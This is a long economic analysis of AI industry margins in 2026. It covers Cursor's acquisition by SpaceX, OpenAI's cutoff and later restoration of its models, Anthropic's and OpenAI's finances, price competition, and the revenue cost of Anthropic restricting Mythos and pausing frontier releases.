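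SpaceX's accounts don't show what has happened to Cursor's margin since then. Its AI segment combines Cursor with Grok, the social network X and computing power leased to Anthropic and Google. The segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), but SpaceX owned Cursor for only about seven weeks of the third quarter. At $4 billion a year, Cursor's revenue would account for roughly $0.5 billion, a tenth of the increase.

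### OpenAI cancels and then returns

On 28 August, two weeks after the sale, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* set the end date at 12 November and said that Cursor would get no future models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

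OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms "based on our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service through distillation, which means training on another model's answers. An independent editor that resells a model is mainly a customer, but one owned by a model developer could also supply its owner with training data.

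Cursor was less vulnerable to losing OpenAI's models than it would have been a year earlier. In July it had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX and offered it on every plan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly at standard prices. European rules offered little protection because they help customers who want to leave a cloud provider, but not customers whom a provider drops.

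OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived in November. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. The editor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models' output. OpenAI said that technical progress by both teams had made it possible. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the sales, because its revenue had been flat for two months.

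OpenAI made the agreement to reach the programmers who use the editor, and SpaceX evidently still saw value in offering a competitor's models beside its own. If Composer and Grok had been good enough for every customer, SpaceX would have had little reason to accept new restrictions in return for Astra.

### Four defences and the threats they answer

An application company can defend its margins by routing work to cheaper models, training its own model, building its product into customers' work and data, or buying from several model developers. These measures protect against different dangers.

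| Defence | Works against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | High model bills | Rivals that route just as well |
| Its own model | A supplier that undercuts its customers | A new kind of product that needs a much better model |
| Workflow and private data | General assistants that copy the basic function | Poor results, or customers who can easily move |
| Several suppliers | One supplier that raises prices or withdraws | Suppliers that all sell competing products |

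Routing is the easiest defence to adopt. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026) says many companies now send most of their work to smaller or specially trained models and keep frontier models for the most complex tasks. But companies such as Databricks sell routing to anyone, so it is hard to stay ahead of rivals by using it. Routing also leaves a company dependent on frontier developers for its hardest work. In ICONIQ's later survey, 80% of companies rented models from developers, down only slightly from 85% six months earlier.

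Intercom, which sells customer support software, trained its own model because it wanted better answers, a different reason from Cursor's. By Intercom's account, its Apex 1.0 model, released in March, beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at customer service (Tunguz, 2026). At one customer, a gaming company, the share of support requests that the AI resolved rose from 68% to 75%.

With that gain, the gaming company's staff handle 25 of every 100 requests instead of 32, or 22% fewer. If Intercom charged a dollar for each request resolved, it would earn $75 on those 100 requests instead of $68. The old model could not resolve almost a third of this customer's requests, even though customer support is the standard example of work that needs only an adequate model. Some of those requests may need a person however good the model is, for instance because only staff can approve a large refund.

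Eoghan McCabe, Intercom's chief executive, argues that a company using the same general-purpose model as everyone else has "no durable differentiation". Tunguz doubts that a specialised model's lead lasts, since general models have tended to catch up. Both models that Intercom's Apex beat now have stronger successors, so Intercom has to keep training to stay ahead. It has an advantage in training because its customers' conversations show which answers solved the problem.

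Jasper shows what can happen to a company that has built little workflow around the model it rents. It sold software that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write advertisements and blog posts, and in October 2022 investors valued it at $1.5 billion. The following month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which let anyone request an advertisement in plain language for free, and much of what Jasper had added to GPT-3 was no longer worth paying for. Jasper cut staff in 2023 and concentrated on marketing departments, which want help with brand rules, approvals and campaigns as well as writing.

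Even free tokens would not have saved Jasper's original product, because it would still have had to compete with its own supplier's free chatbot. By Lightcap's test, Jasper was the kind of company that a much better model makes pointless.

Other companies seem to have drawn the same lesson. In ICONIQ's ranking of the uses companies were building for, financial services rose from eighth to third and healthcare from eleventh to fifth, while customer support fell from third to sixth. A general assistant can't easily replace software that follows a hospital's rules and connects to its records. But the rankings only show where companies hope to find good margins, and it will take a few years of accounts to know whether they were right.

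A company that rents its model can lose access to it quickly. In 2025, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf, another AI coding editor, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf kept working with models from other developers, but programmers who wanted Claude could easily switch to another editor. The sale to OpenAI later fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company.

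A company with several model suppliers can still depend on one of them. Having several suppliers helped Windsurf survive, but the others couldn't replace the model many customers had come for. The average company in ICONIQ's survey uses 3.3 providers, yet the share using Anthropic rose from 51% to 81% in six months.

Anthropic acted against Windsurf, and OpenAI against Cursor, when a competing developer was buying the company or had just bought it. Anthropic had kept supplying Cursor even after Claude Code became Cursor's direct rival. An independent application company is therefore probably more likely to be undercut by its supplier than to be refused supply. The risk of losing supply matters most when the owners want to sell the company, because the developers with the most reason to buy it are also those whose rivals have the most reason to object.

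The amount of notice a company gets also matters. Windsurf had only days, while Cursor's contract gave it eleven weeks, which was enough time for customers to try other models and for the companies to start negotiating.

### Does Cursor support the argument or undermine it?

Cursor is good evidence that a product can succeed without the best model. Its own model, Composer, scored a few points below the leading models and cost about a tenth as much per task, and Cursor's revenue roughly doubled between February and June. Its gross margin improved around the time it released Composer 2. Cursor could build Composer 2 because Moonshot had published an adequate model, which is consistent with the argument.

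Cursor's example is much weaker evidence that controlling the customer relationship is enough to earn good margins. Cursor had that relationship when its margin was −23%. Programmers could switch editors in minutes, and Cursor's main supplier sold them an alternative. Cursor's customers were valuable mainly because it could use what it learned from them to train a model, which made it partly a model developer. Even then, it had only just begun to make a gross profit by April.

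Cursor's sale to SpaceX can be read as evidence that a coding product needs its own model, or that its customers and harness are valuable in themselves. Cursor said it needed far more computing power to build stronger models, which suggests that it didn't expect to stay competitive by adapting other companies' open-weight models. Moonshot's later K3 was also much more expensive to run than its predecessors, so starting from a free model was becoming less of a bargain. But SpaceX already had Grok and a vast number of processors, and it still paid $60 billion in shares for a company with customers and a harness, which suggests that a good model alone wasn't enough to win programmers.

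Nobody can know whether Cursor would have earned good margins on its own. Before the sale, it forecast more than $6 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and it was already making a profit on its corporate customers. If sales to those customers had kept growing faster than sales to individual subscribers, its overall margin would have risen even without a better model.

Coding is also an unusually hard market for an application company to keep its margins in. The work uses a great many tokens, customers can compare products on the same bug, and the model developers want the market for themselves. A company that sells hospital billing software uses fewer tokens per customer and is harder to replace, so it could earn considerably higher margins with the same rented models.

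## Can the companies that train the best models keep their margins?

Anthropic and OpenAI both train models at or near the frontier, but only Anthropic comes close to covering its costs. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue covered 97% of its operating costs, including research on future models. OpenAI, according to press reports, spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. So having one of the best models doesn't guarantee a profit. How long such a model can support a profit depends on how far rivals push prices down and how much each new model costs.

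### Three kinds of profit

A developer's gross margin deducts only the cost of running a model for customers. The return on a model over its life also deducts what the developer spent to create it. The company's overall profit also deducts spending on the next model, which isn't earning anything yet.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the difference with an invented example in an August 2025 interview with John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on a second model. In 2025 the second model earns $2 billion, and the company spends $10 billion on a third.

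| Year | Revenue from the current model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model on sale brings in revenue of twice its training cost, yet the company's loss grows 80-fold in two years. These figures exclude the cost of serving customers. At a gross margin of 50%, such a model only breaks even, and at 40% it loses a fifth of its training cost.

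The newsletter Understanding AI compares this to a growing chain of shops. A new shop loses money at first, so a chain that keeps doubling its openings can report record losses even though every shop eventually makes a profit. The comparison is too favorable to AI companies in one respect, because an old shop can keep its customers for decades, while a frontier model starts losing them within weeks.

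Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably made too little gross profit in its four months as the company's leading model to cover research and development spending in the four months before its launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Epoch adds that GPT-5 could still have been a good investment, because it attracted customers and investors, and because some of the research behind it should help later models.

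The threshold argument matters here because, if it is right, a company may not need to train the next model. If the company in Amodei's example skips the $10 billion model, it makes $2 billion in 2025 instead of losing $8 billion. But if its customers' requirements keep rising, they will soon leave for a better model. The median frontier version on OpenRouter lost 96% of its share within a year. At that rate, in a market of constant size, the $2 billion would shrink to about $80 million.

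If customers' requirements are fixed, a company whose model meets them can stop training better models without losing customers to a rival's better one. But rivals will also meet those requirements, and then compete on price. The company would therefore have to charge much less for its current model, though it would save the cost of training the next one. It would do well only if few rivals could meet the requirements or if its customers found it hard to switch.

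### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it went public in November 2026. The table combines figures from Sacra's *Anthropic* and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first quarter's computing cost and operating loss were calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
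|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$567 million |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing, which are unrelated to the cost of running or training a model.

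In these accounts, Anthropic's revenue over the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on computing, for both research and customers, was a little over four times as high. In Amodei's example, by contrast, revenue and training costs both rise tenfold a year, so the losses keep growing. Anthropic's operations also brought in $6.6 billion in cash over those nine months, after using up $2 billion in the same period of 2025. For now, revenue from its current models roughly covers the cost of developing the next ones.

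Anthropic's gross margin is less certain because it depends on which costs count as serving customers. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) gives a range of 65% to 85%. The higher figure comes from the filing, which records $4.8 billion in direct costs on $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months. The lower figure comes from an analyst who also counted fees paid to cloud partners and the cost of computing for free users. If all of Anthropic's computing costs were included, even those for training, the margin before cloud partner fees would still be 43%.

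Even 65% is higher than the 40–50% that Evans reported for model developers in July, and far above Anthropic's 2024 gross margin, which was −94% according to Tunguz. He quotes Dylan Patel's estimate that a megawatt of computing power costs $10–15 million and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. That would be a margin of 70–80%, which is within Nicolas's range, but it is based on the most Anthropic has earned per megawatt.

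### How much have price cuts cost Anthropic?

Lower prices reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The figure includes both contractual discounts and price reductions on new model versions. Without the lower prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

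The third quarter ended too early to show the effect of the autumn's larger price cuts. The cheaper Opus 5.5, for example, was on sale for at most eleven days of the quarter. Sacra estimates that, despite the cuts, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

Among Ramp's customers, spending on tokens had nearly stopped growing by then. In October, it rose by 0.5% for Anthropic's tokens and 2.1% for OpenAI's. Kharazian reports that the average price per token fell by 21% in a month. If both companies' prices fell by that much, customers used about 27–29% more tokens while paying almost the same amount.

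Developers have to pay to serve those extra tokens. A company with $100 of revenue and $35 of serving costs has a gross margin of 65%. If usage rises by 28% while revenue rises by only $1 and the cost per token stays the same, its margin falls to 56%. The real effect is probably smaller, because part of the fall in average price comes from customers choosing cheaper models, which usually also cost less to run.

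### Spending promises and stated risks

By early November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated from the original filing that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of $630 billion in computing deals, even if it didn't need the capacity.

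At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts with customers for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, but it owed $69.8 billion over the following twelve months. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to make two years of payments at that level with no revenue.

The payments grow after that. By Sacra's figures, about $378 billion falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. If Anthropic spent that much on computing each year, it would need about $200 billion of annual revenue to keep its third-quarter ratio of $1.72 in revenue per dollar of computing. That is three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. This estimate is rough, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years and Anthropic will sign more contracts.

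According to Fortune (2026), Amodei warned in February 2026 that building data centres even slightly too early could be "ruinous" for a developer. He expected extraordinarily capable models within one or two years, but thought trillions of dollars in revenue could take another one to five years to follow.

Anthropic does not treat its next model as optional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. He attributes the slower third quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice compared with its competitors'. People disliked several versions of Opus, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. (Astra arrived late in the quarter, so it can explain only part of the slowdown.)

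The company also depends on a few large customers. Five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers this large have the most to gain from testing every alternative and the best chance of getting a discount.

### OpenAI's revenue stalled while its losses continued

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini describes. The report attributes this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) also notes that customers had stopped increasing their spending.

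Annualised revenue is an informal measure, and published figures for OpenAI conflict. In early October, Tunguz wrote that the company was approaching $70 billion in annualised revenue. According to Landymore, OpenAI adds its current subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, so a small change in recent usage can move the total by billions of dollars.

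Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. OpenAI is private, so outsiders can't check this against full accounts, but the figure is plausible. The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026, or about $11 billion a quarter. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate.

OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025, according to *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. Its inference costs quadrupled that year to $8.4 billion, but its other costs were larger. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites accounts that show OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion in 2025, so it would have lost more than $12 billion even if inference had been free.

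Differences in customers probably explain much of the gap between the two companies. Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a customer who gives Claude more work generally pays more. Most of ChatGPT's users pay a fixed price or nothing at all. OpenAI reaches far more consumers than Anthropic does, and serving them costs a lot.

Much of the money also goes to suppliers. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in 2025 costs went to Microsoft, which rents it computing power and competes with it in office software. A cloud company can therefore earn money from a frontier model even when the model's developer doesn't.

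### The case that margins will fall

How much an open-weight model limits what a frontier developer can charge depends on what failures cost the buyer. For each finished attempt by the frontier model, a buyer should pay at most the open-weight model's price plus the savings from avoiding failures. If an open-weight model costs $0.40 per task and fails 15% of the time, while a frontier model fails 5% of the time, that maximum is $0.40 plus 10% of the cost of a failure.

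| Cost of a failure | Highest price for the frontier model | If the open model's price halves | If the open model fails only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| $100 | $10.40 | $10.20 | $5.40 |

On routine work, where failures cost little, a cheaper open-weight model lowers the frontier developer's highest price the most. On work where failures are expensive, a cheaper open-weight model has almost no effect on that price, but a more reliable one cuts it nearly in half. Frontier developers should therefore worry more about open-weight models becoming more reliable than about them becoming cheaper, at least for their most profitable customers.

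Several large companies are adding to the competition. In October, 6.3% of businesses on Ramp paid SpaceX for AI, up from 4.1% in September. Kharazian expects a three-way race to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December, and can recover the training cost by renting out the computers that run it.

Tunguz recalls that people were already asking in early 2025 whether model developers would become the airlines of the AI industry, with high costs, low margins and similar products. Airlines commit to aircraft and schedules long before they know how many seats they will sell. Once a flight is due to leave, one more passenger costs little, so almost any fare is better than an empty seat. Competing airlines all have the same reason to cut fares, and passengers can easily compare them.

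A developer that can't cancel its computer reservations is in a similar position. Suppose it has paid $600 for the capacity to do 100 jobs and charges $10 for each. If it sells all 100, it makes a $400 profit. If customers want only 60 at that price, it breaks even, and it has a reason to sell the other 40 very cheaply because the computers would otherwise sit idle. But if rivals do the same and the price falls to $5 for everyone, the developer loses $100 even if it sells all 100 jobs.

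In 2026 the shortage of computing power kept this from happening to Anthropic, which had to rent extra capacity at a premium. The danger will be greater when its reserved capacity comes into service. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company usually books computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. If demand grows more slowly than developers all expected when they signed their contracts, they could all have too much capacity at once.

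The comparison with airlines is weaker in other ways. Any airline can buy the newest Boeing, but a developer doesn't have to sell its best model to its rivals. Seats on two flights to the same city are close substitutes, while two models can differ greatly in how often they finish a long task. A developer's researchers also sometimes find a method that halves the computing power needed for the same work within a year, and an airline can't cut its fuel use that way.

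### The case that large developers can keep their margins

Thompson defends the frontier developers by distinguishing research costs, which stay the same however much a company sells, from serving costs, which grow with sales. If the tokens behind each dollar of revenue cost 50 cents, a company spends $50,000 to serve $100,000 of sales and $50 million to serve $100 million. A company that hosts a free model avoids only the research costs and must still pay to serve it.

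How much a lower serving cost protects a developer depends on its sales. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and 40 cents serving each dollar of sales, while a company hosting a free model spends 50 cents for the same work. The developer saves 10 cents on each dollar, which covers the research once its sales pass $100 billion a year. If it saves 20 cents, sales of $50 billion are enough. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, about $68 billion annualized, lies between the two.

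Efficient serving could therefore protect a few very large developers and do little for smaller ones. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google have as much computing capacity or more, and they can host open-weight models. A frontier developer keeps its advantage over them only if its model needs less computing per finished task than the open-weight models do.

Nicolas accepts that any one model loses its lead in three or four months, but argues that a developer can stay ahead by releasing the next one before rivals catch up. By his count, Anthropic and OpenAI have a median release cycle of eight weeks, about half the time that open-weight models need to catch up. He describes the industry as a race to win and says it is a mistake to look for a lasting barrier to competition.

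As evidence, Nicolas points out that a token from a closed model on OpenRouter cost 4.3 times as much as one from an open model in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October. But the premium in dollars fell by more than half, from $0.93 per million tokens ($1.21 versus $0.28) to $0.44 ($0.52 versus $0.084). That premium helps pay for research, and to earn the same total in October, developers of closed models had to sell and serve more than twice as many tokens as in January.

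OpenAI's experience in the autumn supports Nicolas's point that models are not fully interchangeable. Astra brought in customers quickly, but revenue then stalled as GPT-6.2 disappointed them. A developer whose margin depends on always being ahead can lose that margin with a single bad release, while still having to pay for computing.

A developer that loses its lead would have more time to recover if its customers found it hard to leave. PitchBook (2026) argues that benchmark leads fade within 6 to 12 months while switching stays difficult for longer, and it treats Claude Code as Anthropic's moat. This argument seems optimistic for coding, where switching is easy, but is more convincing for a bank that has connected Claude to its records.

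The filing gives some indirect evidence of loyalty. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. But many customers could still have left. Retention would be the same if the customers who provided half of the earlier revenue had left and the rest now spent 18 times as much.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that there is $1.70 of revenue for every dollar spent on model development. The cost of serving customers has to come out of that $1.70, so a developer with this ratio needs a gross margin of at least 59% to recover its development spending. It would get back $1.11 per dollar spent at Anthropic's lower margin estimate of 65%, and 56 cents at OpenAI's 2025 margin of 33%.

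### What the developers are doing about it

Model developers are selling more finished products, as Narayanan and Kapur expected. Anthropic took in $6.9 billion from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026. It also charges customers eight cents an hour, on top of token costs, to run their agents in Anthropic's harness. Running an agent nonstop for a month would cost an extra $58, and the fee wouldn't fall with token prices.

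A model developer that sells applications can drive away customers who sell competing ones. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. A developer must weigh the margin on its own application against the model sales it may lose. Coding was clearly worth that risk for Anthropic, but a small specialised market may not be.

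Developers have also given customers cheaper choices. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by more than 80%. A company that moves work from Fable to Sonnet pays Anthropic 80% less for the same number of output tokens, but it might otherwise have moved that work to an open-weight model and paid Anthropic nothing.

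Anthropic also plans to lower its costs by replacing expensive short-term computing with long-term capacity, including its own data centres. If that works, its margin could recover even while prices fall. But the company would also have more fixed costs, so a fall in demand would do more damage, as a shortage of passengers does to an airline.

Some developers have begun to offer other companies' models, which is the clearest sign that they take the commodity argument seriously. OpenAI made a deal with Baseten, which hosts AI models, to resell open-weight models. Elon Musk said that SpaceX's Grok assistant would use whichever model was best for a task, even if SpaceX hadn't made it. Tunguz describes reselling as a high-margin business because the reseller collects a fee without paying to run the model.

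A high margin on a cheap product may still be very little money. Suppose OpenAI sells a task on its own model for $1 and keeps 60 cents after serving costs. If it resells an open-weight model at 10 cents a task and keeps a fifth, it earns two cents, and needs 30 such tasks to replace one of its own. (OpenAI's actual terms may be quite different.)

Reselling makes more sense as a way to keep customers who would otherwise leave. OpenAI would still bill them and could offer them its next frontier model when they had harder work. Tunguz also expects that a reseller could record which models suit which tasks and use that data to train its own. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell several developers' models, including Claude, to their cloud customers. A model developer that relied on reselling for its income would have to compete with them for customers they have served for years.

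## Can a developer hold back its best model and still sell successful products?

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, although its most capable models were on general sale for only three days that quarter. A developer should lose little by holding back a better model if products need only an adequate one. But if buyers switch to the most capable model available, it should lose customers within weeks, as OpenAI did when GPT-6.2 disappointed them. How much it loses also depends on what rivals are selling at the time.

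Suppose a developer has finished a model with a quality of 100 but sells only an older one with a quality of 90. A rival's model costs the same to run. The table shows what the developer loses by waiting to sell the newer model.

| Rival's quality | If buyers need only 80 | If buyers value every point at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | Nothing | Keeps its customers, but its margin per task falls from 3 to 1 |
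| 95 | Nothing | Loses its customers, and with them a margin of 1 per task |

A developer that is far enough ahead keeps its customers whichever kind of buyer is more common. A delay would clearly show which kind is more common only if it let a rival overtake the developer, and most delays in 2026 did not.

### Claude Mythos, February to June

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). On 7 April it gave one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of partners so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison,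 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

Other customers could buy Opus 4.6, which was two months old and broadly weaker than Mythos, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In mid-April Anthropic added Opus 4.7. AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* calls it the company's public flagship and reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT on a coding test. So Anthropic was selling a competitive model while holding back a better one.

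Anthropic's sales grew quickly while it restricted Mythos. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), and about $11.6 billion of that came in the second quarter. This was 6% more than the company's projection of $10.9 billion (Futurum Group, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). But the restriction may still have reduced sales, because Anthropic knew about it when making the projection, or could easily have allowed for it.

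Anthropic's customers also didn't leave for OpenAI in numbers visible on OpenRouter. Users there spent more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's until GPT-6 Astra came out in September. For most of the spring, Anthropic's customers had no clearly better model to switch to.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." OpenAI caught up in July, about five months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models. The public could buy one for only about two weeks of that time.

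It is hard to estimate how much money that cost, because the February version may not have been ready to sell. Anthropic was also short of computing power, so offering a bigger model to everybody might have left less capacity for existing customers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the safety decisions Amodei lists were costly, but thinks other considerations compelled the company to make several of them.

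The restriction didn't keep the ability scarce for long, either. Constantin reports that by early October, six months after the restricted release, Anthropic was saying that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If a developer waited that long to sell such an ability, customers could already get most of it elsewhere.

### Two government restrictions in the summer

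Anthropic put Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, on general sale on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Its other models stayed on sale.

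Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the company restored access on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls without explaining them.

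Anthropic has published no figure for sales lost in those three weeks. In its prospectus, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warns that similar orders could do "significant reputational harm". The prospectus also describes an earlier dispute, in which the president told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Any government sales lost because of that dispute would fall in the same quarter as the June withdrawal.

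The withdrawal is also a poor test of customers' loyalty, because few companies can build a product around a new model in three days. Almost all the teams using Fable through Vercel in July were new to it, probably because most had not had time to try it in June.

The episode is a practical reason for application companies to build products that need only a good enough model. A product that worked only on Fable would have been unusable until July, while one that worked on Opus kept working that June.

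OpenAI faced a milder restriction. It limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Lawfare reported in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. OpenAI is private and doesn't publish monthly accounts, so outsiders can't isolate the restriction's effect on its sales. The restriction didn't leave OpenAI far behind, because GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched Fable 5 in July. The government had restricted both of the leading American developers that summer, so neither had much chance to win customers from the other.

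### Anthropic's November pause

In November Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. It separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety measures caught up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither step affected the models already on sale, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

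Amodei announced both on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said the training delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how well it follows people's intentions and values). No incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

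*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors didn't seem to mind. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* had already reported the training delay eleven days earlier, based on the prospectus, which also included a warning that safety measures could slow the company's revenue growth and its progress against competitors. Rumours had also spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and these could have moved the share price too, though some experts thought them overblown.

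It is too early to see any effect on sales. The release pause had been public for less than a week by 5 December, and a training delay can't reduce sales until the new model would have been ready.

By a rough calculation, a six-week delay might cost Anthropic $1.4 billion, or less than 2% of a year's revenue. At the end of October, its revenue was running at about $80 billion a year, or $9.2 billion in six weeks. Suppose all its customers left as fast as OpenRouter's customers leave an ageing frontier model, with half gone in twelve weeks. Revenue would then be down 29% by the end of the delay and about 15% on average. The loss would probably be smaller, because most large companies switch more slowly than that. But the calculation also assumes that every customer returns as soon as the new model is released, and the loss would be larger if some stayed with the rival.

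The delay may also set Anthropic's research back by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since research continues during it (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Better methods found in December can still go into a model whose training starts in January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether there was any real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use its computers for the later stages of training.

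Moving staff could be the more expensive decision. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic also held back its model when it was under little financial or competitive pressure, whether by choice or by chance: it had just completed a very successful share offering, and OpenAI's revenue was flat. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should ask whether the people who can pause a release would keep that power after a missed revenue target. The events of 2026 do not answer that question.

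### Why Anthropic wants to stay near the frontier

Anthropic gave its original reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. The paper argued that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in very capable models, and that some safety methods work only on large ones. A laboratory that studied only small models might therefore miss those dangers. The company acknowledged that its own work might speed up the race.

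This is a reason to have a frontier model, but not necessarily to sell one. Anthropic said in the same statement that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have become as popular, but ChatGPT's early start made using it a habit, which has outlasted OpenAI's technical lead. Holding back may do a developer the most harm when a market is new and people haven't yet chosen a product.

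Frontier research has since become too expensive to fund without customers. Even a company that wanted frontier models only for safety research would need someone to pay computing bills of billions of dollars a quarter.

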